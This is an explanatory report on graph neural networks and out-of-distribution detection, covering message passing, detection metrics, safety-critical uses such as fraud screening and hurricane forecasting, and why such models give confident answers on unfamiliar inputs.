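# Reliability requirements for graph neural networks in safety-critical applications

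## What is a graph neural network, and when is its input out of distribution?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for items that are linked to one another, such as substations joined by power lines, bank accounts joined by payments, or atoms joined by chemical bonds. It uses each item's properties and connections to make predictions about single items or the whole network. Like other neural networks, it learns from examples, and its accuracy on a new input depends on how closely that input resembles them. An input is in distribution (ID) if it belongs to the population the model is meant to handle, and out of distribution (OOD) if it does not.

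The distinction matters most in safety-critical applications, where a wrong output can lead to physical harm, and in high-security applications, where an adversary chooses inputs to make the system fail. An application can be both. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training.

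### One round of message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. For a bank account, these might be its age and payments per hour. The adjacency matrix records the edges. It is a square table with a row and a column for every node, containing a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (Ju, Yi and colleagues, 2024) represents a graph as the pair $\mathcal{G} = \{X, A\}$, where $X$ contains the node features and $A$ is the adjacency matrix.

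In message passing, each node collects information from its neighbours and combines it with its own. For example, in a graph of four accounts, A, B and C have all paid one another, and D has transacted only with C. Each account has one feature, its number of payments per hour.

| | A | B | C | D | Feature | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
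| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

In the simplest version, every node replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. A and B both average 3, 0 and 3 and get 2. C averages all four numbers and gets (3 + 0 + 3 + 6)/4 = 3, while D averages its own number with C's and gets (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. B was idle before the round and A was not, but now they have the same number and can't be told apart. This averaging reduces noise, but it can also erase what distinguishes a node from its neighbours.

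A working GNN adds learned weights and a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The graph convolutional network, the standard model in the experiments of Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, computes

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{h_j W}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\Big)$$

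Here $h_j$ is node $j$'s current list of numbers, which starts as its features. The sum runs over the neighbours of node $i$, written $\mathcal{N}(i)$, and $i$ itself. $W$ holds the learned weights, with a separate set for each round, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. The number of nodes in the sum is $d_i$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ has roughly the same effect as the averaging above, scaling down contributions to and from well-connected nodes.

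In a second round, information travels one link further. D averages its own 4.5 with C's 3 and gets 3.75. C's 3 is itself an average that includes A's feature, so D's result depends on A, although no payment passed between them. Raising A's feature from 3 to 7 would move D's second-round value to 4.25. After $L$ rounds, a node's representation depends on everything within $L$ links of it, a neighbourhood known as its ego-graph.

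### From logits to an answer

The final layer gives each node one raw score per class, called a logit. Suppose the model sorts accounts into ordinary and fraudulent, stops after one round, and multiplies each account's value by 0.5 for the first class and by 1 for the second. Account A, with the value 2, gets logits of 1 and 2. The softmax function then raises $e$ to each logit and divides each result by their sum: $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the model gives A a 27% probability of being ordinary and a 73% probability of being fraudulent. D, with logits of 2.25 and 4.5, gets a 90% probability of being fraudulent.

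Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so they cannot express the answer "neither". They also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 11 and 12 give the same 27% and 73% as logits of 1 and 2. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* that adding the same constant to every logit does change the energy score, a warning signal that detectors compute directly from the logits.

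So far the model has made predictions about single nodes. In a graph-level task, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic, the whole graph is the input. The model then needs a readout, a step that pools all the nodes into one representation; averaging over the four accounts would give 2.875. OOD detection can also be node-level, which checks one node inside a network, or graph-level, which checks a whole graph. A molecule made only of familiar types of atom can still be OOD if the atoms are arranged in a new way.

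### Linked nodes are not independent samples

Many machine learning methods, including most OOD detectors for images, assume that samples are independent, so one photograph has no influence on the next. Separate molecules fit that assumption tolerably well, but nodes in one network do not. If one gang opened ten accounts, those accounts are not ten separate pieces of evidence about fraud. Message passing adds another dependence. A change to A altered the result for D, so it could also change whether a detector accepts D. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore define detection for a node together with its ego-graph.

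*Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) goes a step further and divides the graph into ego-graphs, one per node, treating each as a sample. Although the ego-graphs still overlap, this makes much of the usual mathematics applicable again. It requires assuming that each ego-graph contains everything in the network that affects the node's label.

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class, as when papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. If A, B and C are ordinary and D is fraudulent, three of the four links in the example join accounts of the same class. But homophily is a poor guide to which nodes are OOD. Cai and colleagues note that two linked nodes from different known classes can both be ID, and that an OOD node can have mostly ID neighbours.

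Evaluations also differ in whether the training graph includes the test nodes. In the transductive setting, the model trains on a graph that contains the test nodes with their features and links, but without their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent until training ends. A fraud model that must classify accounts opened next month is used inductively. A good transductive result is weaker evidence for that use, because in transductive training the model could learn from the nodes it was later tested on.

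### Out of which distribution?

An input is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to a specified distribution. Cai and colleagues define OOD detection relative to a reference population, $P_{\text{in}}$, and let the departures that count as OOD vary by application. A detector assigns each node or graph $z$ a score $S(z)$, with higher scores indicating stronger evidence that $z$ is OOD, and flags $z$ when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

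Much of the literature defines OOD relative to the training data, but other references are possible. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) discusses CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from a vast collection. Its training data could no longer be used to decide which inputs to reject, so researchers now count an image as OOD if it fits none of the class names that the user supplies. The survey also gives an older definition, under which OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" make OOD partly a matter of choice under that definition as well.

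Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. A graph's inputs include both features and connections, so *What Information Matters?* (2026) distinguishes feature shift from structural shift, in which the distribution of connections changes. It treats a joint shift as the more realistic case.

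Researchers produce such shifts for tests in several ways. The examples below come from Wu, Chen and colleagues; from the whole-graph benchmark that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) present in *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection*; and from *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026).

| What shifts | How a test produces it |
|---|---|
| Features | Random interpolation creates new node features on the original graph (Wu, Chen and colleagues) |
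| Connections | A randomly generated graph replaces the original (Wu, Chen and colleagues); or the model trains on the best-connected 60% of nodes and faces the least-connected 20% (*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*) |
| Graph size | ID and OOD molecules come from one collection but differ in size (Wang and colleagues) |
| New classes | Some classes stay out of training and appear only in the test (Wu, Chen and colleagues) |
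| New region | The model trains on German users of the streaming site Twitch and meets Spanish, French and Russian ones (Wu, Chen and colleagues) |
| Passage of time | The model trains on papers from before 2015 and meets papers from after 2017 (Wu, Chen and colleagues) |

The region and time tests are still in use, and *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) includes both. They are realistic, but several properties of the graph can change at once. The Twitch networks, for example, differ in size, density and how links are distributed among users, so a detector that flags the Spanish network may be reacting to any of these differences.

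A graph can also shift while all the simple counts stay the same. In one of their synthetic tests, Cai and colleagues rewire the links to change which features appear on linked nodes. They keep each node's features and number of links fixed, as well as the number of links between each pair of classes.

The Twitch data also show that whether a user should be flagged depends on the choice of reference. The nodes are users, and the model has to predict whether a user streams mature content. In the 2023 paper the German network is ID and the French one is OOD, so a good detector flags French users. A year earlier Wu, Yan and colleagues, with the same first author, had used the regional networks for the opposite purpose, requiring a model trained in one region to predict well in the others. *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) does the same, with the French and English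 networks as its final test. In that setting the model should predict correctly for French users, so flagging one is a false alarm.

The same French graph can be ID or OOD, depending on what the application is meant to reject. If it is meant to reject unknown classes, the graph is ID, since its users fall into the same two classes as the German ones. If it is meant to reject everything outside the region covered by its training data, the graph is OOD. A detector that flags 90% of French users has a 90% false-alarm rate on that network by the first standard and catches 90% of OOD inputs by the second.

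### Two neighbouring tasks

Anomaly detection looks for data that differ from what is considered normal in an application. A fraudulent payment of a well-known type is an anomaly but is ID for a classifier trained to recognise that type, while honest customers in a newly opened market are normal but may be OOD. Anomaly detection and OOD detection coincide when the normal population is also the reference population, and Wang and colleagues used this overlap to run 18 detectors of both kinds on the same 35 datasets. Yang and colleagues note that, in practice, anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single class, whereas an OOD detector usually works beside a classifier that must still distinguish the known classes.

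Training a model to generalise has a different aim, which is good predictions on the shifted inputs themselves. In outline, Wu, Yan and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_f \max_{e} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss of } f \text{ in environment } e\right]$$

that is, pick the model $f$ whose average loss in its worst environment is smallest. An environment might be a region or a year. One system may need both abilities, generalising over the variation it accepts and flagging the rest. And being OOD is a matter of membership, so it does not settle whether an answer is right: a model can misjudge an ID account and get an OOD one right by luck.

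### AUROC and FPR95

Reports of how well detectors work mostly use two measures. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID one, with ties counted as half. Suppose four ID nodes score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two OOD nodes score 4 and 6. The OOD node scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one OOD and one ID node, so the AUROC is 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

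AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working system needs one. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. At this threshold the detector also rejects 5% of ID inputs, so a bank with a million ordinary payments a day would send 50,000 of them for review.

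Wu, Chen et al. and Cai et al. use FPR95 in this sense. Other papers instead use it for the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, reports this second version.

The choice can change how well a method appears to work. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports both versions for the same image classifiers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adding synthetic outliers to the training cut the error by more than half on one version (from 51.70% to 23.96%) but by only about a tenth on the other (from 30.84% to 27.71%).

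## Which safety-critical applications use graph learning?

Graph neural networks are used daily at an online checkout, in weather forecasting and in route planning. In automated driving, network security and medicine, the best-known results come from recorded or simulated data. Bahi (2026) surveys twelve fields in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* and finds that the designs with the best leaderboard scores are seldom deployed.

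Researchers often describe all these applications as safety-critical, but whether a wrong output can cause physical harm depends on what happens between the output and the action. The applications range from systems where a score above a threshold triggers a refusal within milliseconds to those where a laboratory spends months testing a prediction before anyone relies on it.

### Payment fraud and money laundering

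Meesho, an Indian online marketplace, runs a GNN at its checkout. Many of its customers pay cash on delivery, and some parcels come back because the address was fake or the buyer refused them. *TRUST* (Y, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that predicts these returns. It uses a graph whose nodes are users and suppliers. Edges connect users who share an identifier, such as a bank account, phone number or device, and users and suppliers who have dealt with each other. Every day, message passing over a graph of the past six months gives each user a list of numbers summarising their connections.

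At checkout, a second network combines that list with up to 50 of the user's recent orders and outputs the probability that the parcel will come back. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system withdraws the cash option. This takes about 25 milliseconds, and the paper describes no human step.

An offline test compared TRUST with XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, on about a million orders, 21% of which came back. Precision, the share of flagged orders that came back, was 68.3% for TRUST and 58.7% for XGBoost. Meesho then compared the two on live orders, raising TRUST's share of traffic from 5% to 95%. With the same number of orders blocked, TRUST's precision was about 9.6 percentage points higher, and the gain lasted for the 16 weeks reported.

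Even so, nearly a third of the flags in the offline test were wrong. A wrongly flagged customer, who would have accepted the parcel, must pay in advance or shop elsewhere, so Meesho can lose a sale but nobody is injured.

The expected shift comes from new customers and from fraudsters who first build up a clean record. Y and colleagues tested 5,000 users who had no returns or cancellations but had links to high-risk users or suppliers. Adding the graph information raised precision from 58.9% to 63.4%, but more than a third of the flags were still wrong. The wrongly flagged users could easily include someone who shares a phone with a dishonest relative.

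*BRIGHT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies a GNN to card and online payments, using data from the marketplace eBay. Each payment is a node, as is each item it uses, such as a shipping address, device or email address. An edge joins a payment to each of its items, so two payments from the same device are two edges apart. The model outputs a risk score for each new payment.

A graph of several months' payments links each payment to later ones, so a model trained on it could learn from events that would not yet have happened at the moment of decision. BRIGHT therefore passes messages only from earlier payments. It also computes the representations of addresses and devices once a day, so only one round of message passing remains at checkout. On a graphics processor, 99% of predictions then take no more than 73 milliseconds, compared with 251 for the full calculation.

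On eBay's data, BRIGHT reached an average precision (precision averaged over all possible thresholds) of 44.2%, against 42.0% for LightGBM, another decision-tree method. The tests were offline, and the team had removed legitimate payments from the sample until about 2.5% of the remaining payments were fraudulent. Real traffic has a higher proportion of legitimate payments, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. For example, if half the flags in the sample are correct, there is one false alarm for every fraud caught. If real traffic has ten times as many legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, the same threshold gives ten false alarms for every fraud caught, and precision falls to 9%.

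Fraudsters also change their methods once a detector starts catching them. *eFraudCom* (2022) presents a prototype for detecting behaviour that distorts the ranking of goods on Taobao, the Chinese marketplace. Its developers reasoned that normal behaviour changes more slowly than fraud, so they used examples of normal behaviour to guide training. In a case study on Taobao data, the prototype still worked after the fraud patterns changed.

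Money-laundering models usually treat accounts as nodes and transfers as edges. Criminals can move a victim's money out of reach through an account the model misses, and innocent customers can lose access to their own money if it wrongly flags them. *AMLgentex* (2025), which provides tools for generating artificial transaction data, trains standard GNNs on days 1 to 56 and tests them on windows of the same length that start later. Performance fell as the test window moved later but began to recover once it overlapped the training window by only about half, so distance in time alone did not predict how much accuracy the models lost.

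Instant payments leave little time for a human decision. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a graph model that scores instant euro payments within 200 milliseconds, so far on simulated data. When its developers exported the model to a portable file format, 12% of the alerts changed. The average score moved by only 0.00000007, so comparing average scores would have missed the problem.

Banks can also use network information without a GNN. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. The system runs LightGBM, a decision-tree method, on 280 features. Of these, 47 describe the customer's network, such as how many connected customers have been named in suspicious-transaction reports. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under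 the previous rules. Zhang and colleagues say decision-tree methods still dominate live anti-laundering systems, partly because a single bank rarely has access to the full transaction graph.

An analyst reviews every customer OCBC's system flags, but this review does not catch customers the model confidently but wrongly clears. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100. A GNN that sorts alerts from an older system can also dismiss true cases. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites one such model that removed over a third of the false alarms and kept 98.8% of the true alerts. This usefully reduces analysts' work, but the model discards 12 of every 1,000 true alerts, and nobody will notice these mistakes if the bank closes discarded alerts unread.

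### Weather forecasting

Weather models treat the whole planet as a graph. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023). It starts with about a million points on a grid of latitude and longitude, whose features include temperature, wind and humidity. Messages carry this information to a coarser mesh of triangles that covers the globe. The mesh begins as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, gives

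$$10 \times 4^6 + 2 = 40{,}962$$

nodes. After several rounds of message passing on the mesh, a final step translates the result back to the grid as the weather six hours later. GraphCast then feeds this output back in as its next input, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. An early error can therefore grow along the way. Lam and colleagues found GraphCast more accurate than the leading physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures.

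The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now runs a weather model based on GraphCast. In *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain that they built this model, AIGFS, by retraining GraphCast partly on NOAA's own data. AIGFS runs four times a day and needs about 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's physics-based model. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better five to six days ahead, but their strength somewhat worse. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) dates the launch to 17 December 2025. NOAA also lists two related systems as operational. One produces 31 alternative forecasts from differently trained copies of the model, and the other combines these with 31 physics-based forecasts.

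The US National Hurricane Center has used another graph-based model from Google DeepMind in its official forecasts since 2025. Google lists its cyclone models under WeatherNext 2, which uses a design called the Functional Generative Network. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced the design, in which GNNs carry information from the grid to the mesh and back. A graph transformer, a network that learns how much weight each node should give to information from other nodes, processes the information on the mesh. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also has a hybrid model, AIFS, which *TCBench* (2026) describes as a graph-based representation of the Earth with a transformer in the middle.

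A technical description of the released cyclone model, *weathernext cyclones*, lists 16 outputs about storms, including wind speed and central pressure. The model draws 32 random numbers for each forecast and uses them to adjust its internal calculations. Repeating the draw gives a set of different but plausible forecasts. Forecasters can take close agreement among them as a sign of higher confidence in the prediction.

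In 2025, a forecasting model's confident predictions helped the Hurricane Center warn that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly to Category 5, although the storm looked weak at first, according to Google's *Ask a Scientist*, a company account. Google credits the extra day of warning with allowing Jamaica to make life-saving preparations. If the confident forecast had been wrong, the warnings could have gone to the wrong places, and people in the storm's path would have lost time to leave.

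Google DeepMind's cyclone model has a strong record so far. The company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that it gives up to an extra day of warning. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September the model had predicted 2026 storm paths more accurately than any other public model or the Hurricane Center's own forecasts. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. He and several Hurricane Center staff co-wrote the model's scientific paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al.). These ties call for some caution, though anyone can compare a forecast path with the path the storm took.

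Human forecasters still decide what to tell the public. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that they blend several AI and physics-based models and issue an update every six hours. Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, showed why they use more than one model. DeepMind's model predicted the landfall location correctly from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, but the Center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength more accurately.

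The mesh is fixed, so the connections between nodes cannot shift, unlike those in a payment network, though the nodes' features can. The model was trained on past storms and does not solve the equations of the atmosphere, so the obvious concern is a storm unlike any in the historical record. Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told Meszaros that forecasters do not know why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong.

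### Drug discovery and toxicity

In a molecular graph, atoms are nodes and chemical bonds are edges. The model outputs the probability that the whole molecule has some property, such as killing bacteria or poisoning human cells. Chemists then decide which molecules to buy or make for testing.

*A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration of drug discovery with a GNN. The team trained the model on measurements of how well 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then used it to rank about 6,000 other molecules from a library of drugs and drug candidates. They tested 99 of the top-ranked molecules, and 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing. One was halicin, which was originally studied as a diabetes treatment and differs in structure from ordinary antibiotics. It cured infections in mice. The team also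 tested 63 of the lowest-ranked molecules, and only two stopped the bacteria. Few searches of this kind test the molecules that the model rejected, although a confident but wrong rejection can cause researchers to miss a useful drug.

Later searches were larger. In *Deep learning-guided discovery of an antibiotic targeting Acinetobacter baumannii*, Liu, Catacutan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about 7,500 molecules and found abaucin, which acts on one dangerous hospital bacterium and spares most others. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured the antibiotic activity and human-cell toxicity of 39,312 compounds, then used models to search 12 million more. They tested 283 of these and found a new class of compounds that reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

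The expected shift is a new scaffold, the core structure to which a molecule's other parts attach. Chemists seek this shift because bacteria have often developed resistance to familiar structures. They want a model to find molecules unlike the antibiotics in its training data, but its predictions have the least support for those molecules. If the model wrongly predicts that a molecule works, the laboratory loses the cost of a test. Wrongly predicting that a molecule is harmless is more serious, but the molecule would still have to pass tests on cells and animals before it could hurt a patient.

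### Road users and traffic control

An automated car must predict where other road users will be in the next few seconds. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020), from Waymo and Google, uses a graph for this. It breaks lane boundaries, crossings and the recent paths of road users into short vectors. One GNN combines the vectors within each line or path, and a second combines information across all of them to predict a vehicle's future path. On recorded drives, VectorNet matched or beat a network that processes the scene as an image, while using over 70% fewer learned weights.

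The car's planning software acts on such predictions, usually with no time for a person to check them. If the model confidently predicts that an oncoming car will turn but that car drives straight on, the two cars can collide. Waymo operates driverless taxis, but VectorNet's results on recorded drives do not show that Waymo's cars use it.

Vehicle trajectory predictors have a known weakness on unfamiliar road layouts. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, altered the shape of the road in existing test scenes, for example by adding bends. In over 60% of the scenes, they found a change that made leading predictors, including the graph model LaneGCN, predict that a car would leave the road.

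Google Maps has used a GNN to predict travel times, a less dangerous task. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She et al., 2021) describes a model that treats stretches of road as nodes and joins those that connect. It cut the number of badly wrong arrival predictions by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney. Drivers act on the predictions directly, but an error mostly makes them late. Roadworks, closures and unusual events are the likely sources of distribution shift.

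In traffic-light control, the graph's nodes are junctions and its edges are the roads between them. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed *CoLight*, which uses conditions at neighbouring junctions to choose which directions get a green light at each junction. They tested it in a simulator, on networks that included 196 junctions in New York. CoLight chooses from a fixed list of signal settings. If none of these gives crossing traffic a green light at the same time, a wrong choice causes queues rather than a crash, though queues can still delay an ambulance. A closed road or an evacuation would produce traffic unlike anything in training.

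### Network intrusion and malware

*E-GraphSAGE* (2022), by Lo, Layeghy and colleagues, detects attacks on computer networks, which are already graphs. It treats each combination of internet address and port as a node and each flow of data between two of them as an edge, then classifies each edge as normal or as a type of attack. The team tested it on public datasets of recorded traffic.

Graph learning can detect malware from the function calls in a program. Each node is a function, and an edge shows that one function calls another. The model classifies the whole graph. *A Large-Scale Database for Graph Representation Learning* (Freitas, Dong and colleagues, 2021) presents 1.2 million such graphs from Android apps, covering 696 families of software.

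Such a detector can alert a security analyst or automatically block the traffic or program, depending on how the organisation sets it up. A missed attack lets the intruder in. A false alarm that triggers an automatic block can also do harm, for example by cutting off a hospital's access to patient records. The detector is expected to face new attacks that differ from those in its training data, and attackers can disguise old ones by rearranging a program's functions. Moving the detector to another organisation also changes the graph, because the computers there communicate in different patterns. Good results on recorded traffic from one network are therefore weak evidence that the detector will work on another.

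### Clinical prediction

One approach to diagnosis treats each patient as a node. In *Disease prediction using graph convolutional networks*, Parisot, Ktena and colleagues (2018) used brain-scan measurements as features and linked patients who resembled one another. In their autism experiment, the links also took account of sex and the hospital where the scan was done. The model correctly labelled 70.4% of 871 people as having autism or not, compared with about 54% for always giving the more common answer.

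The experiment was transductive, so the people in the test were already in the graph during training. A patient at a new hospital would have no hospital links to the earlier patients, and both the scanner and the patient's pattern of links would be absent from the training data.

A doctor would normally see such an output before acting on it. If the doctor trusts an output that is confident but wrong, the patient may miss a needed treatment or receive the wrong one. But the study used archived scans, so it does not show how often doctors would follow the model or catch its mistakes.

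### Automatic and checked outputs

Among the GNNs in daily operation described above, Meesho's is the clearest case of one whose output takes effect automatically, and its errors cost money. The hurricane models directly affect people's lives, but forecasters interpret their output first. Automated driving could combine physical danger with unchecked output, which neither of these does, because a car has to act on its predictions within a fraction of a second. Fraud and intrusion detection are better described as high-security applications. Legal classifications may differ.

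A check also has to be able to reveal the model's errors. Measuring whether bacteria grow gives a result that is independent of the model. Hurricane forecasters can compare the AI model with physics-based ones, and a conventional solver can check a GNN's answer about a power grid. OCBC's analysts have a weaker check because the written explanation they receive with each alert is generated from the ten features that most influenced the model's score. It therefore presents the case against the customer using the same information that led the model to flag them.

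The table lists the applications by evidence of use, starting with those in daily operation.

| Application and evidence | Nodes; edges | Output and who acts on it | Cost of a confident error | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weather:** daily operation at NOAA and the National Hurricane Center | Points on a global mesh; links between them | Forecast; human forecasters check it | Late or misplaced warnings | Storms outside the historical record |
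| **Cash-on-delivery abuse:** daily operation at Meesho | Users and suppliers; shared identifiers and dealings | Risk of return; the checkout acts automatically | Lost sale or returned parcel | New customers, changed tactics |
| **Travel times:** in use at Google Maps (2021) | Stretches of road; connections | Arrival time; drivers act on it | Delay | Closures, unusual events |
| **Antibiotic discovery:** laboratory and mouse experiments | Atoms; bonds | Activity or toxicity; experiments check it | Wasted test, lost drug or missed toxicity | New molecular scaffolds |
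| **Payment fraud:** offline tests on eBay data | Payments and the items they use; use of an item | Risk score; meant for real-time decisions | Stolen money or a refused customer | New fraud patterns |
| **Money laundering:** GNNs in papers; OCBC's live system uses another method | Accounts; transfers | Risk score; analysts usually check alerts | Lost funds or a wrongly accused customer | New laundering methods |
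| **Road users' movements:** recorded drives | Lane lines and paths; links among them | Future path; the car's planner acts on it | Collision | New road layouts |
| **Traffic lights:** simulation | Junctions; roads | Signal setting; the controller would act automatically | Queues, delayed ambulances | Closures, evacuations |
| **Intrusion and malware:** recorded traffic and collected programs | Network endpoints or functions; data flows or calls | Attack label; an analyst or an automatic block | Break-in or lost service | New attacks, another network |
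| **Clinical prediction:** archived scans | Patients; similarity | Diagnosis; a doctor would check it | Wrong or missed treatment | New hospitals and scanners |

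## Why do graph models give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs, and what does flagging them gain?

Confident errors are the most harmful in these applications because an automatic system or a hurried reviewer acts on a score of 99% without checking it. A neural network can give such a score to an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Some causes of this overconfidence are common to all neural networks, and others come from message passing.

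### No room for "none of these"

Because softmax probabilities must add up to 100%, logits of 8 and 1 give

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{1}} \approx 99.9\%$$

whether the input is a typical fraud, a new kind of business account or a row of random numbers. The 99.9% only compares the two known classes. An account can look far more like fraud than like ordinary use and still look very little like either.

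Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, attribute the problem to training, which teaches a classifier only the features that separate its own classes. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped so heavily with those for cats that a detector measuring distances between features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. By the same reasoning, a GNN trained to separate ordinary accounts from stolen ones need not learn the features that distinguish a money mule's account.

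Adding a class for "anything else" works if the designers can guess what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

### Confidence can grow with distance

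One might hope that a model at least becomes less sure as inputs get stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network the opposite happens. ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. A network built from it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax depends only on those gaps. For almost any $x$ there is therefore a class $k$ with

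$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

where $f_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The fraud model from the first section, whose logits are 0.5 and 1 times an account's value, behaves this way.

| Account's value | Logits | Probability of fraud | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 73% | −2.3 |
| 4.5 | 2.25 and 4.5 | 90% | −4.6 |
| 20 | 10 and 20 | 99.995% | −20.0 |

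If the training data contained no value above 6, the last account is the most unusual of the three, yet the model's prediction for it is the most confident. The energy score also fails, because it falls as the accounts become more unusual, when higher energy is supposed to indicate an OOD input.

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann found the same failure in GNNs in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024). They replaced the features of some nodes with random numbers far outside the normal range. On three graphs of papers, authors and products, the plain energy score separated these nodes from normal ones with an AUROC between 26% and 43%, which is worse than guessing. In their own detector, adding a term that penalises distance from the training data raised the AUROC from 1.4% to 89.8%. They also note that earlier studies found GNNs underconfident on familiar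 data, so testing on familiar data does not reveal this problem.

Hein and colleagues point out that refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help, because confidence is high on these inputs. Their theorem does assume that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness can't, but the size of a payment or the number of payments in an hour has no natural limit. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, avoid the problem by returning to nearly equal probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that receives the probability there instead.

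### Neighbours, degree and size

Message passing can hide a strange node and make a normal one look strange. Suppose an account making 40 payments an hour is linked to nine accounts that make 3 each, and one of those nine has no other links. After one round of averaging each account's value with its neighbours' values, the strange account has the value (40 + 9 × 3)/10 = 6.7, and the neighbour with no other links has (40 + 3)/2 = 21.5. A detector that looks for high values would flag that normal neighbour first.

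When Fuchsgruber and colleagues scored each node on its own features, they separated nodes with random features from the rest with an AUROC of 99.7%. Two versions that mixed in the neighbours' scores reached only about 62%. But mixing helped when the out-of-distribution (OOD) nodes belonged to a class missing from training, raising the AUROC from 79.2% to 91.7% in one version. Because of homophily, an OOD node often had OOD neighbours whose scores helped identify it, and some detectors are designed to use this.

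A node's number of links, its degree, matters as well. The graph convolutional network divides each contribution by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, which behaves like an average only if linked nodes have similar degrees. Take a hub with 99 neighbours, each of which has three links, and give every node the same feature $h$. Counting each node itself, $d_i$ is 100 and $d_j$ is 4, so the hub's result is about

$$99 \times \frac{h}{\sqrt{100 \times 4}} + \frac{h}{100} \approx 5h$$

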